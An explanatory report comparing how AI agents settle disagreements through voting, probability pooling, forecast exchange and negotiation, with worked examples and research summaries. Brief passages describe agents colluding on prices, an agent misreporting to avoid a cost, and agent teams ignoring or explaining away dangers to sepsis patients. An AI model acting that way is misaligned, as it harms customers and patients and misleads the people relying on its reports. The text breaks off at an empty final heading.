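# How artificial agents settle disagreements: deliberation, negotiation and competition compared

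## Kinds of disagreement, and what a better outcome means

An artificial agent is a system that chooses actions to achieve a goal. In a language-model agent, a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) chooses those actions based on the situation. When several agents work together, or meet as buyers, sellers or rivals, they often judge the same facts differently or want different things. Computer scientists, economists and philosophers have studied many processes for settling such differences, including voting, the exchange of forecasts, discussion, formal debate, bargaining, market competition and binding contracts. Most of these involve deliberation, negotiation or competition. Which process gives the best result depends on what the agents disagree about and whose benefit counts.

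### One purchase, three disagreements

Two firms buy a batch of electronic components together, and each leaves the purchase to its own agent. Agent A estimates a 10% chance that the batch is faulty, while agent B estimates 40%. An inspection costs $20,000 and would reveal any fault in time for the supplier to replace the batch for free. Without an inspection, a faulty batch would cost firm A $40,000 in repairs and firm B $60,000. The agents must decide whether to inspect and, if so, who pays.

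Whether to inspect depends on the probability of the loss. The two firms' combined expected loss, which is the loss multiplied by its probability, is $10,000 on A's figure and $40,000 on B's. A $20,000 inspection is therefore worth its price only if the probability is above 20%, as B believes. This disagreement is factual because the agents assign different probabilities to the same claim, and they would do so even if one owner held both firms.

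Evidence can close such a gap. Suppose both agents began with a prior (the probability an agent holds before seeing its evidence) of 10%. Only B has read a test report, which is six times as likely to come from a faulty batch as from a sound one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, multiplies the odds of a fault by six. Odds of 1 to 9 become 6 to 9, a probability of 6/15, or 40%. If B passes the report on, and A has no evidence of its own, A should arrive at 40% too. If they had started with different priors, the same report would have moved both, but their probabilities would still differ.

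Now suppose both agents accept 40%. Without an inspection, firm A's expected loss is $16,000 and firm B's is $24,000, so the inspection saves $40,000 and costs $20,000. The $20,000 difference is the joint surplus, the parties' total gain over the no-deal outcome, which here is using the batch unchecked. Firm B must pay whatever part of the inspection fee firm A does not, so the agents have a conflict of interests, meaning that they rank the possible outcomes differently even though they agree on the facts. Firm A gains if it pays less than $16,000, and firm B would gain even if it paid the whole fee.

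That leaves a wide range of deals that benefit both firms, and several defensible rules for choosing one. If each firm pays $10,000, firm A gains $6,000 and firm B gains $14,000. If they want equal gains of $10,000, firm A pays $6,000 and firm B pays $14,000. If they pay in proportion to their possible repair costs, firm A pays $8,000 and firm B pays $12,000. Agents are in normative disagreement when they accept that a deal would benefit all of them but hold different principles for choosing among the deals.

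The term "normative disagreement" comes from Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. They worried that companies would train negotiating systems separately and release them with incompatible ideas of fairness. In one of their games, two players get 4 and 1 if both choose the first option, 2 and 2 if both choose the second, and nothing if their choices differ. A rule that maximises the total picks the first option, and a rule that protects the worse-off player picks the second. A third reasonable rule, which maximises the product of the expected payoffs, picks a fair coin toss between the two, giving expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5. Impartiality does rule out some deals. Given a choice between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial rule favours the second, although the player who would get 11 prefers it. But two agents that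 each insist on their own rule for choosing among the remaining deals can still end up with nothing.

Real disputes mix the three kinds. As long as agent A maintains that the probability is 10%, firm A's expected loss is $4,000, and A can justify offering no more than that towards the inspection. Accepting 40% would raise the most it could sensibly pay to $16,000. Agent A therefore does better for its firm by treating B's test report as unconvincing, so an argument about components may really be about money. The agents can also use money to get past a disagreement about facts. If B offers to pay the full price of the inspection, they can close the deal without agreeing on the probability.

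### Deliberation, negotiation and competition

What separates the three processes is what the agents put in, what each party gets rewarded for and how the process ends.

| Process | What goes in | What earns the reward | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberation | Estimates, evidence and arguments | A correct judgement | The judgements meet, or a deadline or vote stops the exchange |
| Negotiation | Offers and counter-offers | Good terms for one's own side | All parties accept the terms, or each falls back on the no-deal outcome |
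| Competition | Rival bids, prices, products or arguments | Winning | A buyer, judge, market or training process rewards the winner |

In the purchase, the agents deliberate when they compare test reports and revise their percentages, and they negotiate when A offers $6,000 and B asks for $9,000. They would compete if each argued for its own recommendation to a manager who adopts one and gives the next contract to the winning agent's developer.

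How the agents are rewarded matters more than the form of their exchange. Agent A might mention that the supplier has delivered forty sound batches in a row. B can largely trust the remark if A is rewarded for a correct joint estimate, but if A is rewarded for paying a small share of the bill, B should ask which deliveries A left out.

### Equilibria and dilemmas

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It assigns each outcome a utility for each player, which is a number expressing how much that player values the outcome. In the purchase, dollars can serve as utilities if the firms care only about money and are indifferent to risk.

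*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) places situations on a scale according to how closely the players' utilities move together. At one end is pure common interest, where whatever raises one player's payoff also raises the other's. At the other end, one player's gain always means the other's loss. The standard case is the zero-sum game, in which gains and losses cancel exactly. Everything in between is mixed-motive. Once the two firms have ordered the inspection, splitting the bill is zero-sum, but the purchase as a whole is mixed-motive because failing to agree can cost both firms money.

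Dafoe and colleagues argue that purely opposed interests are rare. There are 144 distinct games in which two players each choose between two actions and rank the four outcomes, and the vast majority contain some common interest. A count of possible games is weak evidence about how often each kind occurs in business or politics, but it does make AI research's attention to pure conflict look odd. In machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers, around 10–15% of citations of multi-agent work were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers.

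Common interest does not guarantee cooperation. The classic illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, after a story in which two prisoners must each choose between silence and confession. With the payoffs that Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, gave to language-model agents, it looks like this (the row player's payoff comes first):

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
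| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 3 by defecting instead of 2. If the other defects, it gets 1 by defecting instead of 0. Defection is better either way, so two players who each follow their own interest end at (1, 1). That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. A move from (1, 1) to (2, 2) would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. A social dilemma is any situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating, although all would be better off if all cooperated. The recent language models in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments consistently defected when they played such games only once.

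More deliberation does not help the players of a prisoner's dilemma, because they have no facts left to settle. A promise to cooperate does not help by itself, since each player still does better by breaking it. Cooperation requires something that changes the payoffs, such as a contract with a penalty or the prospect of meeting again.

### Better by what measure, and for whom

Whether anyone should want to change those payoffs depends on who the players are. Suppose two suppliers make the components, and each can keep its price high (cooperate) or undercut the other (defect). The payoffs in the table are their profits in units of $10,000. Under competition both undercut, and each earns $10,000. If they negotiate a price agreement and keep it, each earns $20,000. The agreement is a Pareto improvement for the sellers and gives them a joint surplus of $20,000. If customers buy the same quantity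 as before and the sellers' costs stay the same, customers pay all of that $20,000. If the higher price drives some customers away, the customers lose more than the sellers gain.

A deal can thus meet every standard the parties apply and still do harm. Dafoe and colleagues accept this as a limit on their programme. They write that competition can reward effort, reveal private information and direct resources to useful places, so a cooperative skill that undermines it may leave society worse off. They cite warnings from law and economics that pricing algorithms may raise the risk of collusion even without explicit communication. They also distinguish the perspective of an individual, who wants to do well in a given situation, from that of a planner, who looks after the welfare of a whole population. The two sellers can consider their price agreement a success while a competition authority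 considers it harmful, even if they agree on all the facts.

Calling an outcome "better" therefore requires saying by what measure and for whom. For factual disagreements, the natural measure is accuracy, but a single case rarely reveals it. If the batch turns out to be faulty, that refutes neither the 10% estimate nor the 40% one. Over many batches, one can check whether an agent is calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone is not enough, because an agent that gives the supplier's average fault rate for every batch can be perfectly calibrated and still not help to tell good batches from bad.

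For a conflict of interests, the joint surplus shows whether the parties missed possible gains, but not how they divided the money. All the ways of splitting the inspection bill described above produce the same $20,000. Each party's share must be measured separately, and the parties' satisfaction is a poor substitute. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a pilot in which agents traded belongings on behalf of 69 employees, people with the weaker model got worse prices but rated their deals just as fair. Outsiders, such as the components' buyers, also need separate attention because nobody represents them in the negotiation.

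Finally, the process itself takes time and computation. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group had about 10,000 agents working at the same time for 88 hours, and they produced 2.7 million messages and roughly 130 billion tokens (fragments of words). Company executives put the cost in the millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). OpenAI reported no run by a single agent with the same budget, so these figures show the resources the group used but not whether it did better than one agent would have. The expense may be trivial for a famous theorem, but in the purchase, the firms would be better off not talking at all if the exchange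 cost more than the $20,000 surplus.

### Where the question comes from, and why it matters now

Research on these processes began with machines that had no conflicting goals. In *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving*, Davis and Smith (1981) described the contract net, a scheme in which a computer with a task to assign discusses it with others that might be able to do it. They called this negotiation, meaning a two-way exchange of information between systems "perfectly willing to accommodate one another" in working on a shared task. That is closer to what this report calls deliberation.

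Research on conflict between agents began a few years later, when Rosenschein and Genesereth studied agents with different goals in *Deals Among Rational Agents* (1985). They showed that such agents can communicate and make deals to coordinate mutually beneficial activity that they could not coordinate otherwise. A Hebrew University history of this research credits the 1985 work with widening the field to include self-interested agents and with coining the term "benevolent agents" for the components of earlier systems. Work on automated auctions, markets and negotiation followed in the 1990s.

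Dafoe and colleagues gave the subject its current name, cooperative AI, in 2020. They defined it as AI research that tries to help individuals, both humans and machines, find ways to improve their joint welfare. They distinguished it from AI alignment, the effort to make a system pursue what its human principal intends. Alignment concerns a "vertical" relation between a principal and its agent, while cooperative AI concerns "horizontal" relations among several principals and takes their preferences as given. Perfect alignment would make agent A serve firm A more faithfully, but it would not settle the dispute over the bill.

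*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible failures along similar lines. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may fall into conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude. The new language-model agents can fail in all these ways, and their builders do not always know the older research. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) warns that the rush of new designs may leave developers with a shallow understanding of decades of established principles, or lead them to abandon those principles outright.

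Two developments have made the question practical. Agents have begun to trade for people, and retailers are split over how much access to give shopping agents to their websites, according to the trade publication PYMNTS (*AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door*, 2026). Agents also work in teams, where a shared goal is less of a safeguard than one might expect. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked single agents and nine-agent teams to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both.

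With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for the next most capable models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and about 5 points or less for the two least capable. Because the goals of protecting patients and saving money conflict, programs that missed more cases also treated patients more cheaply, so the teams did worse only if patients come before the budget. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, with agents keeping to their assigned modules and ignoring, explaining away or passing on dangers that a lone agent would have fixed. A group chat partly helped some models, and mutual review did not reliably help. A written safety specification, together with one agent that had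 the authority to enforce it, brought the teams back to the level of a single agent.

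## Voting and averaging without discussion

The simplest way to settle a factual disagreement is to ask each agent for its judgement separately and combine the answers by a fixed rule, such as a majority vote or an average. This takes little computation because no agent has to read what another has written. Discussion takes more, so it is worth using only if it produces better answers than voting or averaging.

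### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for voting is the jury theorem, published in 1785 by the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet. It assumes that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that each voter has the same chance of choosing correctly, independently of the others. If that chance is above 50%, a larger group with an odd number of voters is more likely to reach a correct majority, and the probability approaches 100% as the group grows. If it is below 50%, adding voters makes a correct majority less likely.

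If five agents vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time. There are ten ways to choose which three are right, so the probability of exactly three correct votes is 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4², or 34.6%. Adding the probabilities of four correct votes (25.9%) and five (7.8%) gives the total. With 101 such agents, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. But if each agent is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time, and asking a single agent would be better.

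Shared errors reduce the gain from voting. Suppose that on half of the questions the five agents draw on the same source and all give the same answer, which is right 60% of the time. On the other half they judge independently, and the majority is right 68% of the time. Overall, the majority is right 64% of the time. Adding agents can never raise this above 80%, because on half of the questions the group is no more accurate than a single agent.

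Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, argue that the theorem's two premises, competence and independence, are hard to satisfy together. Votes come closest to independence if one holds fixed the question and the evidence that all the voters share. But some shared evidence is misleading and makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right, which violates the competence premise. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that the infallibility of huge groups follows only from unjustified premises, but they defend the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that as the group grows, the majority's error rate approaches the probability that some shared cause pushes the voters' accuracy below 50%. Shared causes that never push it that low only slow the majority's progress towards the truth.

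### How often language models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random picks among the wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random picks. Part of the excess would arise even between unrelated models, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but shared errors make a vote less reliable whatever their cause.

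Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction matters because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance.

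A standard formula converts correlation into an effective number of votes. If *n* voters' errors have an average correlation of *r*, the group's vote share is about as steady as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent voters. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas unanimous independent voters of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) tested trading calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models and found a correlation of 0.96. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, but would have been right 64.9%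 of the time if the errors had been independent.

Asking one model several times helps even less. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that checked facts, mathematical solutions, code and common misconceptions. They modelled each vote as the result of a hidden score that all voters partly share. The median correlation between hidden scores was close to 1 for repeated answers from one model and about 0.6 for open-weight models from different families. Under their formula, if each agent is right 80% of the time and the correlation is 0.6, a majority vote among infinitely many agents would still be wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one agent.

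Choosing models from different developers reduces shared errors less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split the rate at which two models accept the same false claim into the product of their error rates and a term that grows with the correlation between their errors. If two agents each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of them. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while cutting each agent's error rate to 15% at the original correlation reduces it to 6.8%. In the experiments, where judgements were read from the models' internal activity, pairing different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, that share rose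 slightly.

Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answers. A researcher can ask two agents whether 61 is larger than 72 and, in a separate question, whether it is smaller. If both agents say yes to both questions, they share at least one mistake, because the two claims cannot both be true. Agents that get both questions wrong pass this check, so it gives only a minimum number of shared errors.

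Voting cannot produce the right answer when every model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 developers all missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. On 79 science questions, at least one model got each question right when the answer options were listed, but all the models missed the same ten without them. When many models guess from a list, one of them is likely to pick the right option by luck. These counts may overstate shared mistakes, because an error in the answer key also makes every model look wrong.

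A majority vote can even be less accurate than the group's best model, because weaker models can outvote a stronger one. Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models, and on a hard set of questions the majority was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best model. But among models of similar accuracy, combining answers from three different models beat combining three answers from the best one by 2.7 points on average. Picking the best model also requires a set of questions with known answers.

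### Averaging probabilities

A vote does not record how confident each agent is. In the components purchase, agents A and B put the chance that the batch is faulty at 10% and 40%, so both would vote that it is sound, yet the inspection pays for itself whenever that chance is above 20%.

Linear pooling takes the average of the probabilities, here 25%. Logarithmic pooling averages the logarithms of the odds, which is the same as taking their geometric mean. A's odds of a fault are 1 to 9 and B's are 2 to 3. Multiplying 1/9 by 2/3 and taking the square root gives odds of 0.27, or a probability of about 21%.

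Neither rule takes account of how the agents arrived at their figures. Suppose they began with a shared prior of 50%, or even odds, and then saw separate pieces of evidence. A's evidence must have divided the odds by 9, and B's must have divided them by 1.5. If the evidence is independent, meaning that one piece gives no information about the other once the true state of the batch is known, Bayes' rule divides the odds by both numbers. The result is odds of 1 to 13.5, a probability of about 7%. This is lower than either agent's figure because each agent has a separate reason to think the batch sound.

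| How the 10% and 40% are combined | Probability of a fault |
|---|---|
| Linear pooling | 25% |
| Equal-weight logarithmic pooling | 21% |
| Bayes' rule, independent evidence, shared prior of 50% | 7% |
| Bayes' rule, independent evidence, shared prior of 10% | 40% |
| Bayes' rule, independent evidence, shared prior of 5% | 58% |

A prior of 10% gives the earlier case, in which only B had evidence. If the prior is 5%, both agents have found signs of a fault, so their combined estimate of the probability of a fault should be higher than either agent's own.

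The calculation also changes when agents share evidence. Suppose both agents start at 50%, read the same supplier report and arrive at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Treating their figures as independent would count the report twice and give odds of 1 to 16, about 6%, when the correct answer is still 20%. More generally, if the agents' remaining private evidence is independent, the combined odds are the product of their individual odds divided by the odds that follow from everything they both know. If they share only the prior, this is the calculation in the table. The rule is difficult to apply when agents report only probabilities, because those figures don't show which evidence the agents share.

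Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that linear pooling can be justified procedurally, as a fair way to give everyone a say, but is not generally justified epistemically, as a way to combine what the agents know. They find an epistemic case for logarithmic pooling when the agents share their information, and for a multiplicative rule like the Bayesian one when it is private.

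A flaw in linear pooling is that the result depends on whether agents update on new evidence before or after averaging. Suppose a new test result is six times as likely from a faulty batch as from a sound one. If the agents update first, A moves from 10% to 40% and B from 40% to 80%, for an average of 60%. If they average first and then update the 25%, they get 67%. Logarithmic pooling gives 62% in either order, but its flaw is that a single agent reporting 0% forces the pooled probability to 0% unless another reports 100%.

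If forecasts are scored by the square of their distance from the outcome (1 for a fault, 0 for none), the average forecast never scores worse than its members do on average. But averaging cannot remove an error that all the members share. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 forecasting questions to three older models, which overestimated the probability of "yes" by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points. Averaging their forecasts would still leave an overestimate of 11 points. Spiro also reports a correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors, but this overstates their similarity. An error here is the forecast minus the outcome, so two agents that gave roughly 50% to everything would have almost perfectly correlated errors because they faced the same outcomes.

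### Weighting votes by confidence

Confidence-weighted voting gives more weight to the votes of more confident agents. Suppose one agent is 90% confident that a batch is faulty, and two others are each 60% confident that it is sound. The group would judge the batch sound by simple majority, or by adding up the percentages, 120 to 90. But if the agents are calibrated, their errors are independent and both answers were equally likely at the start, the proper weight is the logarithm of each agent's odds of being right. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the odds, so the two agents have combined odds of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, against the confident agent's 9 to 1. The odds of a fault are therefore 9 to 2.25, a probability of 80%.

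The method fails if an agent is overconfident. If the first agent states 90% confidence but is right only 60% of the time on such questions, the true probability of a fault is 40%, and the weighted vote picks the wrong answer. A developer can reduce this risk by testing each agent on past cases and replacing its stated confidence with its measured accuracy.

Calibration does not correct shared errors, though. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 of 46 difficult science questions, and on ten of those they chose the same wrong option. Both models were highly confident in these shared answers, so giving more weight to confidence would have reinforced the errors. The sample is small, but Kohli's larger test suggests the same problem. Weighting the nine models by their accuracy on questions with known answers raised the group's accuracy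 only from 72.0% to 72.2%.

Agents can also express degrees of support on a ballot. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) tested cumulative voting, in which each agent divides up to 25 points among the proposed answers, and approval voting, in which each agent can approve as many answers as it likes. After a few rounds of discussion, approval voting failed to produce a decision in 59% of cases because the agents often approved every answer.

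### When majorities contradict one another

A decision usually rests on several connected questions, and majority voting on them can produce a contradiction even if each agent's own views are consistent. Suppose three agents advise on the purchase. They agree that an inspection makes sense if and only if the risk of a fault is above 20% and the supplier would replace a faulty batch in time.

| | Risk above 20%? | Replacement in time? | Inspect? |
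|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Agent B** | Yes | No | No |
| **Agent C** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority can accept both conditions for an inspection but reject the inspection itself. This problem, called the discursive dilemma, is the starting point for judgement aggregation, which studies how to combine yes-or-no judgements on connected questions.

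Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that changing the voting rule cannot remove the problem without giving up something we might reasonably expect of a rule. For connected questions like those in the table, no rule can do all of the following: accept any consistent set of views from each agent, count all agents equally, decide each question only from the votes on that question, decide every question in the same way, and always return a complete and consistent set of answers.

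If the agents vote on each of the two conditions and derive the decision from the results, the firms order the inspection. If they vote only on the decision, the firms don't order it. Suppose each agent is independently right 70% of the time on each condition. When both conditions hold, voting on the conditions leads to the correct decision 61% of the time, compared with 49% for voting on the decision. When neither holds, voting on the conditions leads to a needless inspection about 5% of the time, compared with about 2% for voting on the decision. The better procedure therefore depends partly on whether a missed fault is worse than a needless inspection. Voting on the conditions also gives agent B a reason to misreport if it cares only about avoiding the inspection, because it can prevent the inspection by denying that the risk is above 20%.

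The agents can also avoid the contradiction by averaging their probabilities and rounding to a yes or a no only once, for the decision itself. If the three agents are certain of their answers, averaging gives 67% for each condition and 33% for both together. These figures are consistent, because two conditions can each be likely without being likely to hold together. The contradiction returns only if the agents round every figure.

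## Exchanging forecasts until agents agree

Pooling formulas combine estimates once, and the result can be wrong because a probability does not show what evidence it is based on. Agents that keep exchanging estimates can do better. Each can infer what evidence led to the other's estimate, revise its own and announce the new figure, which the other can then interpret in the same way.

### Aumann's theorem

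Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two agents have a common prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. A fact is common knowledge between two agents if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Agents make their probabilities common knowledge by announcing them to each other and trusting the announcements.

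In one of Aumann's illustrations, two agents share a coin of unknown bias and consider every bias equally likely. Each tosses it once in private. Agent A sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while agent B sees tails and puts it at 1/3. Once they exchange these figures, each can infer the other's toss, and both move to 1/2. They get there by combining the evidence from both tosses, not by averaging their forecasts. If both had seen heads, they would have moved from 2/3 to 3/4, whereas averaging would have left them at 2/3.

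The proof starts from the smallest set of possibilities that the agents commonly know to contain the truth. A's evidence divides this set into groups of possibilities that A cannot tell apart. If A's estimate is common knowledge, it must be the same in every group. The probability of the event given the whole set is a weighted average of A's estimates in the groups, so it equals A's estimate. The same reasoning applies to B. Since the agents have a common prior, they assign the event the same probability given the whole set, so their estimates are equal.

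### An exchange, step by step

Suppose the firms' batch of components came from one of four production lines, each equally likely. Lines 1 and 4 make faulty components, and lines 2 and 3 make sound ones. A's delivery note shows only whether the batch came from lines 1–2 or lines 3–4. B's note shows only whether it came from line 4. The batch in fact came from line 1, so A considers lines 1 and 2 possible and estimates a 50% chance of a fault. B considers lines 1, 2 and 3 possible and estimates 33%.

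| Announcement | What the listener learns |
|---|---|
| A: 50% | Nothing, because A would announce 50% with either version of its note |
| B: 33% | The batch is not from line 4, which A already knew |
| A: 50% | The batch is not from line 3, because A would then have switched to 0% |
| B: 50% | Nothing more, and the agents agree |

B changes its estimate because A repeats its own. Aumann used an example with this structure to show that agents can know each other's estimates and still disagree. Before either announces anything, A can work out that B's estimate is 33%, and B can work out that A's is 50%. But B can't rule out that A has the other version of its note, which would leave A unsure whether B's estimate is 33% or 100%, so the estimates are not yet common knowledge.

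Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that such an exchange always ends in agreement if the agents' evidence can take only finitely many forms, because each informative announcement rules out some of the finitely many possibilities. However, for any number of steps, they could construct a case in which both agents repeat the same conflicting estimates until the last step and then agree.

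Agents whose forecasts match may still change them. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) constructed an exchange in which two rational agents announce 25% four times in a row and then both move to 75%. A system that stops as soon as the figures match would have stopped at 25%. They also proved that almost any finite series of estimates could come from rational agents, as long as nobody contradicts an announcement of 0% or 100%. An outsider who sees only the figures therefore cannot tell whether the agents are reasoning well or being stubborn.

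### How many messages agreement takes

In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson (2005) proved that two agents with a common prior can approximately agree after exchanging at most 1/(ε²δ) messages. Here ε is the largest gap between their estimates that they will tolerate, and δ is the probability, under the common prior, that the gap is still larger than ε after the exchange. If both numbers are 0.1, the agents come within 10 percentage points of each other with 90% probability after at most 1,000 messages. This limit does not depend on how much evidence they hold.

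The proof tracks the average squared estimate over all the cases the prior allows. An agent that always estimates 50% has an average square of 0.25. If it learns enough to say 0% in half the cases and 100% in the other half, the average square rises to 0.5. The average square rises by more than ε²δ whenever the listener's new estimate differs from the one just announced by more than ε in at least a share δ of cases. Since the average square can't exceed 1, this can happen at most 1/(ε²δ) times.

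Aaronson also constructed cases in which agents that announce their estimates come close to this limit, because each announcement settles one difference and creates another. Announcing one's best estimate is not always the quickest way to agree, since in some of these cases the agents need only two short messages if they add noise to what they reveal.

During a rational exchange, the forecasts should follow an unbiased random walk. After A announces 50%, an observer who knows the four production lines but has seen neither note expects B to reply 33% with probability 3/4 and 100% with probability 1/4, which averages 50%. Aaronson (2015), in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, notes that hardly any human disagreements look like this, since people can usually predict which side a friend will still be on after hearing their opinion. In the example, A knows that B will reply 33%,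 so Aaronson's further claim that the speaker cannot predict the direction of the reply is too strong. The limit on the number of messages does not depend on that claim.

The calculations are a bigger obstacle than the messages. A fully Bayesian agent has to consider every combination of evidence that the other might hold. Aaronson found a procedure that imitates such agents. Its running time does not grow with the amount of evidence, but it grows exponentially with 1/(ε⁶δ³), which is a billion when ε and δ are both 0.1. Aaronson concedes that the procedure is not practical.

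### Agreement through calibration

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces Bayesian rationality with a condition that ordinary forecasting systems can learn to meet. Two agents forecast a long series of outcomes, such as whether each day's batch of components is faulty. They see different data about each batch and take turns announcing forecasts until their forecasts are within ε of each other. Then they learn whether the batch was faulty and move on to the next.

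An agent is conversation-calibrated if its forecasts are right on average given both its own figure and the one it is answering. For example, if A is conversation-calibrated, then across all the days when B announced 40% in the first round and A replied 20%, 20% of the batches were faulty. The same must hold for every other pair of figures and every round in which A speaks. Bayesian agents with a correct prior meet this condition automatically, but an agent can also meet it without a prior by correcting its forecasts against past outcomes.

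The condition guarantees that error falls whenever the agents disagree. On the days in the example, B's forecast of 40% has an average squared error of 0.20, and A's reply of 20% lowers it to 0.16. The reduction of 0.04 is the square of the gap between the two forecasts, and the same holds for any other pair. If the agents still disagree by at least ε on at least a share δ of days, one more round cuts the average error over all days by at least ε²δ. Squared error lies between 0 and 1, so there can be at most 1/(ε²δ) such rounds, the same limit that Aaronson found for Bayesians.

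With ε and δ both at 0.1, that is 1,000 rounds, although realistic agents would need fewer. An agent that always forecasts 50% has a squared error of 0.25, so a pair that starts out no worse than that can improve for at most about 250 rounds.

The agents can also exchange recommended actions, such as "inspect" or "don't inspect", instead of numbers. They stop when each expects to lose at most ε, on a utility scale from 0 to 1, by following the other's recommendation instead of its own. Each round of disagreement raises average utility by at least εδ, so there can be at most 1/(εδ) rounds, or 100 for the same values. This limit is lower than the one for exchanging numbers because the gain in utility is proportional to the disagreement rather than its square. However, agents that accept the same action may still hold very different forecasts, so the two limits apply to different kinds of agreement.

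To learn to be conversation-calibrated for numerical forecasts, Collina and colleagues' method needs on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) past cases, which is again a billion for these values, before any constant factor. The running time is now manageable, but few buyers will see that many batches.

### Agreeing without sharing what they know

Agents can agree without pooling what they know. In a simple case adapted from *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), two agents each see the result of a different fair coin toss and estimate the probability that the results match. Whatever they see, both say 50%, so they agree at once and learn nothing from each other. If either agent revealed its result, the other would know for certain whether the coins matched.

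Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis had already shown in 1982 that agents can agree without pooling all their evidence, but that such cases are rare. If each coin landed heads 51% of the time, an agent that saw heads would announce 51% and one that saw tails would announce 49%, so each agent's forecast would reveal what it saw. But if the agents round their forecasts to the nearest five percentage points, both figures become 50% again and no longer reveal this.

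The coins are an extreme case of complementary information, in which each piece is worth more once the other is known. With information substitutes, such as two reports of the same test on the same batch, knowing one piece makes the other less valuable. When Bayesian agents agree, they do pool their evidence if it consists of substitutes in a precise technical sense.

The 2025 study by Collina and colleagues generalises this to a "weak learning" condition. It requires that whenever a model with both agents' data can beat a constant forecast, some model with only one agent's data can beat it too, if only slightly. If either agent could use its own data to improve on a flat 30% across all the batches for which the agents settled on 30%, it should have revised its forecast. Once neither can improve alone, the condition implies that a model with both sets of data could not improve on 30% either.

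The condition holds for linear models, which add up weighted contributions from each piece of data. If the sum helps predict faults, then A's part or B's part must help at least a little. The agents can therefore use the protocol to become about as accurate as the best linear model trained on all their data, without sharing any of it. This guarantee doesn't help with the two coins, because the best linear model also predicts 50%.

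*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows that agents who exchange recommended actions can need arbitrarily many bits to reach agreement, even in some problems they could solve with a short exchange. As a problem requires more communication, the benefit of agreeing in this way falls exponentially. The paper also shows that a fixed amount of communication is enough under the weak learning condition or a version of the substitutes condition. So in the problems where agreement is known to pool information, the agents could also have exchanged the useful part of that information directly.

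### When the assumptions fail

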